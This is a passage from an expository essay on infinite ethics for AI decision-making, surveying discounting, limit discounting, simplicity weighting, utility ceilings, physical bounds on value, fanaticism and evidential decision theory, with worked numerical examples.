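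The discount appears only in the third step, and it comes from requiring a finite total. Someone could accept stationarity and independent trade-offs, care equally about every generation, and conclude that some streams have no finite value.

The main objection to discounting is that it counts later people for less. At 1% a year, one life today counts as much as about 23,000 lives in 1,000 years, or more than 500 million in 2,000 years. Ramsey thought discounting "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". The dispute has continued since, and *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018) presents it as one between Ramsey and Patrick Suppes on one side and Koopmans and Kenneth Arrow on the other. People often prefer to have their own pleasures sooner, but that preference is about their own lives. An AI that learned it from their shopping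 would have no good reason to apply it to strangers born later.

A better defence of discounting is that humanity might die out. Like the robot's discount, a discount for this risk is based on a belief, and it treats future lives as fully valuable if they happen. But it doesn't reliably keep totals finite. Ord points out that even if the yearly risk of extinction is constant, uncertainty about how low it is can make the expected length of the future infinite. Suppose an AI assigns a probability of 1/2 to a yearly risk of 1/100, 1/4 to a risk of 1/200, 1/8 to a risk of 1/400, and so on. These risks imply futures that last 100, 200, 400, … years on average. Each possibility adds 50 years to the expected length, and there are infinitely many of them.

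A fixed discount also treats the risk as unchangeable, so an AI that used one would miss the main benefit of preventing extinction, which is that later people get to live.

### Letting the discount vanish

Limit discounting uses discounted sums without favouring earlier people. Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, look at the discounted lead of stream u over stream v:

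(u₁ − v₁) + d(u₂ − v₂) + d²(u₃ − v₃) + …

As d approaches 1, this lead may settle at a value, grow without limit or keep fluctuating. Stream u is at least as good as v if the lowest level that the lead keeps approaching is zero or more. The rule satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and stationarity, and it can compare every pair that overtaking or catching up can. But it sometimes treats two streams as equally good when catching up ranks one higher. For example, if a stream has 1 unit on days 2, 4, 8, 16, … and nothing on other days, catching up counts a one-day delay of the stream as a loss, while limit discounting does not.

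Jonsson and Voorneveld trace limit discounting to three principles. The first is strong Pareto, and the second is that adding the same stream to both options doesn't change their ranking. The third, the Compensation Principle, says that if a stream has a long-run average, postponing it by one period and giving the new first generation that average yields an equally good stream. For example, 1/2, 1, 0, 1, 0, … is exactly as good as 1, 0, 1, 0, …. Any ranking that satisfies the three principles agrees with limit discounting whenever the difference between two streams has a finite sum or eventually repeats. An AI can ask people whether they accept these principles, but it can't tell from their judgments about finite outcomes whether they accept the Compensation Principle.

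Some pairs of lives remain incomparable. For example, one life's running total reaches 1 on day 4 and stays there except when it drops to 0 on days 6 to 11, 24 to 47, 120 to 239, and so on. Each drop begins on day n! and ends just before day 2 × n!. As d approaches 1, this life's discounted value keeps swinging between about 3/4 and 1, so limit discounting can't compare it with a life that has 0.9 units on the first day and nothing afterwards.

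Reinforcement learning has two related criteria, which apply to policies. A policy is a rule that specifies what to do in each situation. The average-reward criterion ranks policies by

a = limit, as T grows, of (expected reward over the first T steps)/T

This criterion needs no discount factor but, like other long-run averages, it ignores finite gains. If a task is certain to end, every policy averages zero, so the criterion ranks success and failure equally.

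The mathematician David Blackwell proposed a finer test in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it has the highest discounted value for every discount factor d close enough to 1. Such a policy always exists when there are finitely many situations and actions. The proof relies on the fact that the difference between two policies' discounted values is one polynomial in d divided by another. Unless this difference is always zero, it equals zero at only finitely many values of d, so one policy has the higher value for every d between the last of these and 1.

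For d close to 1, a policy's discounted value is roughly a/(1 − d) + b, where a is the policy's long-run average value per period and b measures gains and losses that the average leaves out. Blackwell's test therefore compares a first and uses b to break ties, like the computable formula for streams that eventually repeat.

*Big Advance in Infinite Ethics*, a forum post, reports a proof by Jonsson that limit discounting can compare any two streams that arise when an agent has finitely many options at each step. Blackwell's argument explains why this works for agents that choose according to their current situation. The result can't hold for every agent, because an agent whose choices depend on the date could produce the life with the ever longer drops using only the rewards −1, 0 and 1.

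Letting the discount shrink to zero makes an AI extremely patient. Suppose it can either produce 1 unit a day forever, starting now, or produce nothing for 1,000 days and then 1.01 units a day forever. With a d of 0.99999, it starts now, because 1.01 × 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰ is slightly less than 1. Under Blackwell's test, it should wait, even if the delay were a billion years. People who reject discounting on behalf of later generations may not have realized that they could be asking for this much patience.

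Dewanto and Gallagher explain that, in practice, it is also hard to determine how close to 1 d must be, and that setting it too close causes trouble. Computers calculate with limited precision, so the small differences that should break ties can disappear.

### Weighting by simplicity

We could weight each location, meaning a particular person or moment, by how easy it is to describe instead of discounting by time. If the shortest program that picks out a location on a universal computer, which can run any program, is L bits long, that location gets a weight of 2^(−L). The weights add up to at most 1 as long as no valid program is the beginning of another. The weighted total is then finite if everyone's welfare stays within fixed limits.

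In a simple example, each person's code is their number in binary, with zeros in front so that a reader can tell where it ends. Person 1 gets 1, persons 2 and 3 get 010 and 011, and persons 4 to 7 get 00100 to 00111.

| People | Length of each description | Weight of each person | Weight of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2–3 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4–7 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/8 |
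| 8–15 | 7 bits | 1/128 | 1/16 |
| … | … | … | … |

The stream 1, 1, 1, … is then worth 1, and 2, 2, 2, … is worth 2. The stream x = 1, 0, 1, 0, … is worth 3/4, and y = 0, 1, 0, 1, … is worth 1/4. If the weights were based on the shortest possible programs, they would be less regular. Person 1,000,000 would count for more than most neighbouring people, because a very short program can produce a round number.

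The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano and others take such weights seriously, partly because they also help people predict their own experiences in an infinite universe. To make those predictions, someone needs a probability of being each of the people they might be. These probabilities can't all be equal, because infinitely many equal numbers add up to zero or infinity. Simplicity weights can serve as probabilities because their total is finite. If they determine how likely someone is to be a certain person, it is natural to let them also determine how much that person's welfare counts.

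Another reason is that merely counting cases can mislead. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and Ben will suffer if this takes more than ten tosses. Ben suffers in infinitely many of the possible outcomes (11 tosses, 12 tosses, and so on) and is fine in only ten. But the chance that he suffers is 1 in 1,024. Supporters of simplicity weights think counting people in an infinite world could be a similar mistake.

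One objection is that the weights depend on the choice of computer. The lengths of the shortest programs on any two universal computers can differ only by a limited amount, but that limit may be large. A difference of 40 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a trillion. Scientists who use simplicity to make predictions can rely on evidence to correct a poor choice of computer, but no observation would reveal that a person's moral weight was a trillion times too small. Also, no program can find the shortest description of every location, so an AI would have to use approximations.

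The weighted total also becomes infinite if welfare grows as fast as the weights shrink. In the simple code, suppose person 1 has a welfare of 2, persons 2 and 3 have 8 each, persons 4 to 7 have 32 each, and so on. Each person then contributes 1 to the weighted total, so the total is infinite. It remains infinite if everyone's welfare increases a millionfold, so the weights can't show that this is an improvement. Supporters could reply that we should weight moments instead of lives, and that no moment can contain more than a certain amount of welfare. Such a limit is plausible for human brains but much less certain for all possible minds.

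The verdicts can also be hard to accept when welfare is bounded. Suppose persons 1 to 3 each have welfare +1 and everyone else, infinitely many people, has −1. The weighted total is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, so an AI using the simple code would consider this a good world. The code fails in finite cases too. If Ann is person 1 and Ben is person 2, an hour of her relief counts four times as much as an hour of his, although the hospital manager considered them equal. In a realistic universe, most of a person's description would probably specify the laws of physics and a position, so people in the same hospital might have similar weights. But their weights could still differ, and hardly anyone thinks that a stranger matters less because they are harder to describe.

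### A ceiling on utility

Designers could instead count everyone equally but limit how much utility any total can provide. For example, if N is the number of happy lives and C is the ceiling, they could use

U = C × (1 − e^(−N/C))

When N is much smaller than C, this is almost the same as N. As N grows, U approaches C without ever reaching it.

A ceiling on utility prevents infinite expected utilities. In a version of the St Petersburg gamble, somebody tosses a coin until it lands tails, and n tosses create 2ⁿ happy lives. The probability of exactly n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so every possible n adds 1 to the expected number of lives, making it infinite. If each life adds 1 to utility up to a ceiling of 10 billion, the gamble's expected utility is only about 34, so an AI would treat it as about as good as 34 guaranteed happy lives.

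The ceiling also affects choices that involve no infinities. The table shows the effect as the number of happy lives grows, again with a ceiling of 10 billion.

| Happy lives so far | Utility left below the ceiling | Utility of a million more happy lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 billion | 999,950 |
| 10 billion | 3.68 billion | 367,861 |
| 50 billion | 67.4 million | 6,738 |
| 100 billion | 454,000 | 45 |
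| 200 billion | 20.6 | 0.002 |

When there are already 100 billion happy lives, a million more are worth less than the first 46 were. An AI in this position would also refuse a 50-50 gamble between gaining infinitely many happy lives and losing 10 billion, because the gain is worth at most as much as the first 454,000 lives, while the loss is worth about as much as the first 780,000.

Ord objects that a ceiling forces us to change our values even in finite cases. We could no longer hold that an extra happy life is equally valuable however many others there are. An AI would have to find out how many happy people live in distant galaxies before it could decide how much effort to spend on a vaccine. Raising the ceiling to 10³⁰ would make this effect negligible for any population we are likely to encounter. But then we couldn't infer the ceiling from people's judgments, just as we can't infer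 a discount factor very close to 1.

In an infinite world, a ceiling can bring back infinitarian paralysis. If infinitely many happy people already exist, utility is at its ceiling whether or not the AI distributes the vaccine. If infinitely many miserable people exist too, the AI needs a way to combine the two groups' welfare before it can apply the ceiling. Designers could apply the ceiling only to the welfare the AI can affect, but then the value of saving a life would depend on how much else the AI could do.

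Still, there is a principled argument for a ceiling on utility. Without one, someone could construct a gamble with infinite expected utility, and any chance of it, however small, would outweigh any ordinary good. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition rules this out. So anyone who accepts their conditions for all gambles, including those with infinitely many possible results, must also accept a ceiling.

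A ceiling might also describe what some people want for themselves, since many would not give up a good life for a tiny chance of an endless one. It is a less convincing account of how they value other people. Few parents would agree that their child's death mattered less because billions of children elsewhere were thriving.

### Denying that infinite value matters

Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What is the Upper Limit of Value?*, leave people's values alone and argue from physics that no decision involves infinite value. The core of their argument is:

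1. Nothing travels faster than light, and usable time is limited, so our decisions can affect only a finite part of the universe.
2. A finite region with a finite amount of matter can be arranged in only finitely many ways.
3. Value matters to a decision only through comparisons between possible arrangements. If there are finitely many of them, the best can be only finitely many steps better than the worst.

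They apply similar limits to economic growth. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 100,000 years, it would become about 10⁸⁶⁰ times larger. But the volume of space a civilization can reach grows at most with the cube of time, so growth at any constant percentage rate must eventually stop.

Some people say a human life is infinitely more valuable than any amount of fruit. Sandberg and Manheim reply that finite numbers can represent this preference if the supply of fruit is finite. For instance, if there can never be more than nine bananas, we could give each banana a value of 1 and each life a value of 10, so that no possible pile of bananas outweighs a life. However, this only works when the outcomes are certain. A 50% chance of saving a life would have an expected value of 5, so the AI would prefer six bananas. To protect the preference in gambles, we have to make the life more valuable,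 and how much more depends on the smallest probability the AI takes into account.

The argument therefore needs a lower limit on probabilities. Sandberg and Manheim imagine that Robert gives up a guaranteed dollar for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of receiving $100 billion. Bank statements, newspaper reports and the word of everyone he knows would not convince him that such an unlikely event had happened. They consider it absurd to choose an outcome that one could never believe had occurred, and conclude that one should ignore probabilities too small for any possible evidence to overcome. This is less convincing when the benefit goes to other people. A parent can care what happens to a child after the parent's death, and an AI can care about people it will never observe.

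The more serious problem is that the physics might be wrong. Sandberg and Manheim themselves accept "a very small but non-zero" probability that the laws of physics allow infinities, which is enough to make the expected value infinite again. A commenter on *The Upper Limit of Value*, a forum post about the paper, puts the probability above 0.1%. That is far above the limit suggested by Robert's case, because ordinary scientific evidence could raise a probability that high to near certainty.

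Sandberg and Manheim answer that we need not weigh the possibility of infinite outcomes by its expected value. People often justify maximizing expected value by pointing out that gains and losses even out over many gambles, or that traders can hedge their risks. Neither reason applies here, because the laws of physics are a single fact that nobody can hedge against. This is a reasonable challenge to expected value, but it accepts that infinite value might be at stake, so the dispute is now about how an agent should treat small probabilities. Even if all value were finite, the upper limit would be so large that fanaticism could still be a problem.

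Grilo (2022), in *Why I am happy to reject the possibility of infinite worlds*, goes further and rejects infinite worlds. He argues that there can be no evidence for them because every instrument has finite range and sensitivity. He points out that measurements cannot distinguish a perfectly flat universe from one with an extremely slight curvature. But if both fit the measurements equally well, the measurements give no reason to set the probability of either to zero.

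One of Grilo's commenters suggests that we only need some chance that the world will end, since this gives us a reason to prefer earlier benefits. In his example, the weights of successive benefits are 1, 3/4, 5/8, 9/16, and so on. These weights never fall below 1/2, so an endless series of equal benefits still has an infinite total.

If known physics is right, Sandberg and Manheim's result is useful and doesn't require changing anyone's values. An AI can compare its options by the finite differences between them, as the Sum of Differences principle recommends. But even an AI that had learned people's values perfectly would be putting convenience ahead of its evidence if it treated a 0.1% chance of infinite value as zero.

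## Acting under uncertainty about infinite effects

An AI rarely knows exactly what an act will lead to, so it has to choose between gambles. A ranking of outcomes is not enough to make that choice. As Meacham points out in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, ranking A above B and B above C doesn't determine whether B is better than an even chance of A or C, because that depends on how much better A is than B and B is than C.

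### Acts with finite effects

The Sum of Differences principle compares two certain outcomes by adding up the differences between them, location by location. Tarsney and Wilkinson extend it to gambles. To compare options P and Q, take every location l and every level of welfare v, and calculate

sum of v × (probability of v at l under P − probability of v at l under Q)

P is better if this sum is positive, or grows to infinity, whatever order we add the terms in. The options are equally good if the sum is zero. A location that doesn't exist counts as having zero welfare.

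For example, suppose an AI chooses between two drugs for three patients in an infinite world. Each drug has two equally likely results.

| Option | Probability | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug P | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 each |
| Drug P | 1/2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 each |
| Drug Q | 1/2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 each |
| Drug Q | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 each |

Everyone else has an even chance of level 1 or level 0 under either drug, so their terms cancel. The three patients can expect 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 units from P and 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 from Q, so P is better. The choice of drug might still affect everyone else. For example, they might reach level 1 if the AI chooses P and a coin lands heads, or if it chooses Q and the coin lands tails. The AI can ignore this effect because their chances are the same either way.

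Tarsney and Wilkinson find that every existing proposal for comparing gambles over infinite worlds implies this principle if it accepts Sum of Differences. So an AI choosing between gambles can also ignore every location that it doesn't predictably affect. That probably leaves only finitely many locations. They think the most likely exception is that random fluctuations might go on producing brains, and even whole galaxies, forever after the universe has run down. An act today could change which of these "Boltzmann brains" appear. But an AI has no evidence about the direction of the change, so it should assign the same probabilities to what happens at each later location, whichever act it chooses.

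### Effects that spread forever

Unpredictable effects also arise long before the end of the universe. For example, Rita's choice between her ethics paper and television changed which children people would conceive. In a talk on the problem, Wilkinson adds that the weather is sensitive to small disturbances, and that one human breath releases about 140 times as much kinetic energy as the flap of a butterfly's wings. Even the movements of one extra person slightly change the other planets' pull on the Earth. Wilkinson estimates that this typically moves the Earth by about a metre after 170 million years and by a billion kilometres after 300 million.

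In a finite world, these effects make it close to a coin toss whether saving five people or saving one will turn out better in the long run. On the philosopher Hilary Greaves's argument, the AI has no reason to expect the random effects of either choice to be better, so they cancel out in expectation, and saving five is still better because it saves four more lives.

According to *Chaos, add infinitum*, this answer fails when the world is both infinite and chaotic, because the usual rules can't compare the possible outcomes, so there is nothing to average. Under overtaking, neither future stays ahead, as in Rita's case. Full anonymity does rank the futures, but the ranking is useless because it treats them all as equally good. Each future almost certainly contains infinitely many people at every level of welfare, so saving five people counts as no better than saving one.

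Tarsney and Wilkinson's principle for gambles can avoid this problem because it compares the chances at each location without first ranking the outcomes. Whether it succeeds depends on what the locations are. If they are positions in space and time, an AI can plausibly assign the same chances to a spot 10,000 years from now whether it saves Ann or Ben. It can't assign the same chances either way if the locations are people. Suppose neither Ann nor Ben has children yet. Ann's descendants can exist only if she lives, Ben's can exist only if he does, and there may be infinitely many of each. If so, saving Ann raises the chances of existing for infinitely many people and lowers them for infinitely many others, so the sum depends on the order in which these changes are added.

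Even with positions, the chances may not match perfectly. If the remaining differences in expected welfare are 1/2, −1/4, 1/8, −1/16, …, they add up to 1/3 in any order, and the AI can include them. If they are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, …, the total depends on the order in which they are added, and the principle yields no answer.

### Predictable effects on infinitely many lives

An AI might also have some evidence that an act would affect infinitely many lives in a particular direction. Our descendants might learn to create new universes, or to build computers that complete infinitely many steps in a finite time and simulate infinite populations. Both are unlikely, but any act that reduces the risk of human extinction makes them slightly more likely. As Tarsney and Wilkinson observe, the principle works best for choices like what to eat for breakfast and worst for choices that shape the long-term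 future.

Some of these cases are still easy. If an act raises the chance of an endless population of happy people, each with a welfare of 1, from 50% to 51%, it adds 0.01 expected welfare at every location and is clearly better. But if the population would contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones, the same act adds 0.01 at infinitely many locations and subtracts 0.01 at infinitely many others, so it is neither better nor worse according to the principle.

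A third case involves the values of a future society. Under one set of institutions, people's welfare would be 2, 6, 2, 6, …, and under a more equal set it would be 3, 4, 3, 4, …. Making the unequal institutions one percentage point more likely changes expected welfare by −0.01, +0.02, −0.01, +0.02, …. Expansionism counts this as an improvement if the people are evenly spaced, but rules that ignore position can't rank it. An AI that influences which values become widespread could face choices like this.

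### Expected value at each location

In *Utilitarianism, decision theory and eternity*, Arntzenius (2014) proposes comparing expected utilities instead of utilities. In the simplest version, we calculate the expected welfare at each location and treat the results as the welfare levels of an ordinary world. Suppose an AI must choose between the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … for certain and a coin toss that gives everyone 2 on heads and 0 on tails. The coin toss has an expected welfare of 1 at every location, so we treat it as the stream 1, 1, 1, 1, … when comparing the two.

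| Option | Location 1 | Location 2 | Location 3 | Location 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain stream | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| Heads | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | … |
| Tails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | … |
| Expected welfare of the coin toss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

The coin toss has higher expected welfare at every even location and the same at every odd one, so it is better by strong Pareto. Arntzenius's fuller proposal is a form of expansionism that adds up expected welfare instead of actual welfare and requires the better option's lead to stay above some positive amount.

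Wilkinson (2020) objects with a case he calls Egregious Energy in *Infinite aggregation and risk*. A new fuel will benefit some people for a limited time, but its pollution will harm everyone who lives after the fuel runs out. The longer the fuel takes to start working, the more people it benefits. Zero is the level of well-being people would have without the fuel.

| Probability | Person 1 | Persons 2–3 | Persons 4–7 | Persons 8–15 | … |
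|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | −1/2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | … |
| 1/4 | 0 | 2 | −1/4 | −1/8 | … |
| 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1/8 | … |
| 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | … |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Expected welfare | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 | … |

Infinitely many groups suffer from the pollution, and each loses 1 unit in total, so every possible result is infinitely worse than not adopting the fuel. Yet each person's expected welfare is positive, so an AI using Arntzenius's method would adopt the fuel even though it could be certain that this would make the world worse.

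Wilkinson considers this a decisive objection, because the point of choosing between gambles is to end up with better outcomes. He admits that some people will find accepting the fuel more plausible than making every individual's prospects worse. Anyone concerned only with their own welfare would want the fuel if asked in advance. An AI that learned what each person wants for themselves could therefore choose the fuel with everyone's approval.

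Meacham raises a different problem for an AI that is unsure about physics. To apply the growing regions, we have to match regions of the same size across possible outcomes, but outcomes with different kinds of space and time may have no common measure of size. Suppose infinitely many children in a line each have a welfare of 2, and an act would reduce this to 1. The AI thinks there is a 90% chance that spacetime is type N if it leaves the children alone and a 50% chance if it acts. Otherwise, spacetime is type L. If we add one child per step in both types, the expected totals after i steps are 2i for leaving them alone and i for acting. But if we add ten children per step in type L, the totals are 0.9 × 2i + 0.1 × 20i = 3.8i and 0.5 × i + 0.5 × 10i = 5.5i. The two ways of growing the regions give opposite rankings, so the AI can't conclude that harming every child is worse. Meacham instead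 pairs up the people in different outcomes and requires the same result whatever order they are counted in. This ranks the harmful act as worse, but like other rules that ignore position, it leaves more options unranked.

Wilkinson's alternative takes the expected value of the differences between whole worlds, as we did when we compared Bostrom's acts A and B by measuring each stream against 1, 1, 1, …. The baseline for the fuel is the world without it. Every possible result is infinitely worse than that world, so the AI rejects the fuel.

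When the differences are infinite, Wilkinson compares them with one another. Suppose a coin toss gives everyone 3 on heads and 0 on tails, and the alternative is again 1, 0, 1, 0, … for certain. Going from 0 for everyone to the certain stream gains 1, 0, 1, 0, …. Going from that stream to 3 for everyone gains 2, 3, 2, 3, …, which is more than twice as much, so the toss is worth taking at even odds. But if the prize is only 2 for everyone and the chance of heads is slightly below one half, the AI can't use Sum of Differences to show that the second gain is large enough. It then needs a stronger rule for comparing worlds, such as expansionism.

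### Fanaticism about finite and infinite goods

An AI that uses expected values in this way must accept any finite loss in exchange for any chance, however small, of an infinite improvement. Tarsney and Wilkinson accept this as a consequence of extending total utilitarianism to infinite worlds.

Fanaticism also has a finite version, which Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, defines as the view that, for any finite good and any probability above zero, there is some larger finite good that is better to have with that probability than the smaller good is to have for certain. By expected value, a chance of one in 10²⁰ justifies giving up one life only if the prize is more than 10²⁰ lives. An AI might therefore find that no achievable finite prize is large enough, whereas an infinite prize would be large enough at any probability above zero.

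Finite fanaticism implies infinite fanaticism. If a tiny chance of some finite good is better than a life that is certain, then the same chance of something better than every finite good must also be better than that life. Infinite fanaticism doesn't imply finite fanaticism, because someone could think that the value of finite goods levels off while an eternal life is infinitely better than all of them.

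Russell reconstructs an argument from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. Suppose an AI can create 1,000 happy lives for certain, or slightly more than a million with a probability of 99%. Most people would choose the gamble. If the AI then keeps accepting a 1% relative cut in its probability of success in exchange for a vastly larger prize, it has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of creating any lives after 1,000 trades. It can continue until the chance is as small as we like. If every trade is an improvement, transitivity implies that the final gamble is better than the certain 1,000 lives.

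An AI can avoid this conclusion only by refusing at least one trade. Beckstead and Thomas argue that refusing would make its choices depend on distant galaxies.

| | Event happens (99%) | Event doesn't happen (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Option X | 1,000,000 lives | 0 |
| Option Y | 0 | 1,000 lives |
| Distant galaxy | 1,000 lives | 0 |
| X and the galaxy | 1,001,000 lives | 0 |
| Y and the galaxy | 1,000 lives | 1,000 lives |

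X is obviously better than Y, because it offers a much higher chance of many more lives. The AI can't affect the distant galaxy, so X should still be better when we include it. The choice is then between a 99% chance of 1,001,000 lives and 1,000 lives for certain, which is the first trade. The same reasoning supports the other trades.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) adds that opponents of fanaticism sometimes have to make choices they already know they would reject if they learned more. Its example is the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know little. Suppose an AI rejects fanaticism and doesn't prefer a particular risky option to a safe one. If it is uncertain enough about how much happiness and suffering the valley contained, then counting the valley in each option's total value can make the risky option at least as likely as the safe one to reach any given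 total, and more likely to reach some. The AI should then prefer the risky option. But it would stop preferring that option if it learned exactly what happened in the valley, whatever that turned out to be. It seems absurd that the AI would need years of archaeology to reach a conclusion it can already foresee.

Russell finds neither argument persuasive, because the general principles behind them count against fanaticism. For example, someone who values money without limit can also foresee reversing her own choice. In a story from *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020), Lin owns a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble that pays in dollars, and she values it above any finite sum. A stranger offers to swap it for an equivalent ticket plus $100, so she spends $50 on the journey to make the trade. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. She would now rather keep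 her own ticket, and she would have felt the same whatever the other ticket had paid. She goes home $50 poorer, although she could have foreseen this. An AI with such preferences would be easy to exploit.

### A contradiction in unlimited value

The principle about distant galaxies has a more serious problem. Russell shows that it contradicts another principle that hardly any decision theorist rejects, using a proof that Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues published in 2009 and that Zach Goodsell later applied to populations. The assumptions are:

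1. Only the number of happy lives matters, and there is no limit to how many an outcome can contain.
2. Stochastic Dominance: a gamble is better if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level.
3. Separability: adding the same background gamble to two options doesn't change which is better, even if all of them depend on the same coin tosses.

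Gamble W is a St Petersburg gamble. It creates 2 happy lives if a coin first lands heads on toss 1, 4 if on toss 2, and 8 if on toss 3, doubling with each further toss. Gambles X and Y also use a separate bonus coin.

| Bonus coin | First heads | W | X | Y | X + Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Toss 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Heads | Toss 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Heads | Toss 3 | 8 | 1 | 15 | 16 |
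| Tails | Toss 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Tails | Toss 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Tails | Toss 3 | 8 | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |

X and Y each create 1 life with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, 7 with probability 1/8, and so on. This is one life fewer than W creates at each probability, so W is better than both by Stochastic Dominance. Suppose one gamble takes place nearby and another in a distant galaxy. By Separability, W in both places is better than X nearby and W far away, which is better than X nearby and Y far away. But however the gambles turn out, X and Y together create exactly twice as many lives as W, so W in both places is also only as good as X nearby and Y far away, which is a contradiction.

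The contradiction couldn't arise if the expected values were finite, because X and Y together would then have an expected value two lives lower than that of two copies of W. Here both expected values are infinite, so adding or subtracting two lives doesn't change them.

Each option has a drawback. If designers give up Stochastic Dominance, it could matter morally which of two fair coins an AI tosses. If they give up Separability, an AI deciding whether to distribute a vaccine might first have to find out what gambles are under way in other galaxies. Designers could keep both principles and avoid fanaticism by capping the value of each region, but then no improvement in one region could make up for a large enough loss in another.

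The contradiction doesn't directly refute Beckstead and Thomas's argument, which needs Separability only for gambles with finitely many possible results. That restricted version is consistent with Stochastic Dominance. But Russell sees no good reason to accept the restricted version that wouldn't also support the general one. He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true.

### One infinite entry

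Suppose an AI has learned finite values for 999 outcomes and an infinite value for one, an endless happy life. It might have learned this from people who said that nothing finite could make up for losing such a life. If the AI multiplies values by probabilities, a 90% chance of endless life ties with a one-in-a-billion chance, because both products are infinite.

Russell and Isaacs describe a better way to represent such preferences. In their example, Maggie values a trip to the aquarium infinitely more than a trip to the park. She always chooses the option with the higher chance of the aquarium, and considers the chance of the park only if her options give exactly equal chances of the aquarium. An AI with these preferences would compare the following options by the middle column alone.

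| Option | Chance of an endless happy life | Ordinary lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Distribute the vaccine | 0.000000001000 | 1,000,000 |
| Do nothing | 0.000000001001 | 0 |

A difference of one in a trillion would lead the AI to do nothing. Estimates of such small probabilities are hardly ever exactly equal, so the 999 finite values would almost never affect a decision. Tiny errors in the estimates could determine nearly everything the AI did. Checking its preferences for consistency would not reveal a fault, since Maggie's preferences satisfy the conditions that Russell and Isaacs defend.

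Averaging many candidate utility functions does not protect an AI from infinite values. If it has 0.1% confidence in a function that gives some outcome infinite value, the average for that outcome is infinite too. People's behaviour is sometimes evidence against such a value. Someone who calls a human life infinitely valuable but drives to the shops for milk accepts a small risk of killing somebody for a small benefit. But people seldom face comparable choices about endless life, so an AI would have much less evidence against giving it infinite value. A ceiling on utility would rule out infinite values, but would also change how the AI values ordinary lives.

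### Copies that choose alike

So far we have assumed causal decision theory, on which an act matters only through what it causes. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what the agent should expect to happen, given that it performs the act. Suppose two identical programs receive the same information in separate hospitals, and each cares only about its own patients. Each can give its own patients 1 unit or the other's patients 2. Neither program can influence the other, so on causal decision theory each should give the unit to its own patients. On evidential decision theory each should give 2 units to the other's patients, because if it does, its copy almost certainly does too, and its own patients receive 2 units instead of 1.

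If space is infinite, there may be infinitely many agents in situations almost exactly like any agent's own. Tarsney and Wilkinson note that, on evidential decision theory, an agent's choice would then change the probabilities of what happens at infinitely many locations, including ones that no signal from it could reach. Meacham adds that an agent could not ignore even a completely disconnected universe if it had worked out from the laws of physics that this universe contained a duplicate of the agent.

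The mild case, in which an act affects only a finite part of the world, would then disappear. Distributing the vaccine would still be better than doing nothing if the copies' choices only help people, because the gains would add up to infinity in every order. Ordinary trade-offs are harder. If an AI saves five people instead of one, and infinitely many copies do the same, infinitely many people gain and infinitely many others lose. If we count copy by copy, each copy adds a net gain of 4. But we can also list six people who lose for every five who gain, and then the losses outweigh the gains. Sum of Differences therefore can't show that saving five people is better than saving one.

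Expansionism still favours saving five if the copies are spread evenly through space and time, because a large enough region contains about five times as many gains as losses. So an AI that considers only its causal effects could mostly ignore the choice of a rule for comparing infinite worlds, but for an AI that also considers its non-causal effects, that choice would matter in everyday decisions.

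A tiny chance of some other infinite good could still easily outweigh the vaccine, even though the vaccine would also have infinite effects, because the copies multiply that chance too. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of creating an endless happy population, infinitely many will succeed.

An AI with only 1% credence in evidential decision theory still faces these problems if it treats uncertainty about how to decide like uncertainty about the world, because the infinite stakes in that 1% outweigh the finite stakes in the other 99%. To keep the stakes of its ordinary decisions finite, the AI would have to be certain that evidential decision theory is false or treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently.

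## Whether human reflection would settle the matter

Every rule for comparing infinite outcomes violates some principle or judgment that many people accept, and people's present preferences don't determine what to give up. An AI might therefore turn to extrapolated preferences and ask what people would conclude if they understood the theorems and had as long as they liked to think. This would settle the matter only if three claims are true:

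1. Consistency: someone who reflected for long enough would reach a consistent view.
2. Convergence: different people would reach the same view.
3. Predictability: an AI could work out what that view is before people reach it.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. Everyone could become consistent and still disagree, and an AI could predict the disagreement perfectly without learning what to do about it. People could also eventually reach the same view through ideas that nobody has had yet, which would make the view hard to predict.

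### What reflection has to give up

Reflection often resolves a conflict by showing that it was only apparent. It can't do that for strong Pareto and full anonymity, because strong Pareto implies that Dense is better than Sparse, while full anonymity implies that they are equally good. Similarly, anyone who thinks Clement is better than Stormy has to give up that judgment or at least one of Askell's four premises. The proof gives no reason to prefer one of these options.

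Consistency alone is easy to achieve. In *On infinite ethics* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a simple, consistent view that ranks worlds with infinite pleasure and finite pain highest, and worlds with infinite pain and finite pleasure lowest. Worlds with infinite amounts of both count as zero, and finite worlds keep their ordinary totals. An agent following this view maximizes the chance of a top-ranked world minus the chance of a bottom-ranked one.

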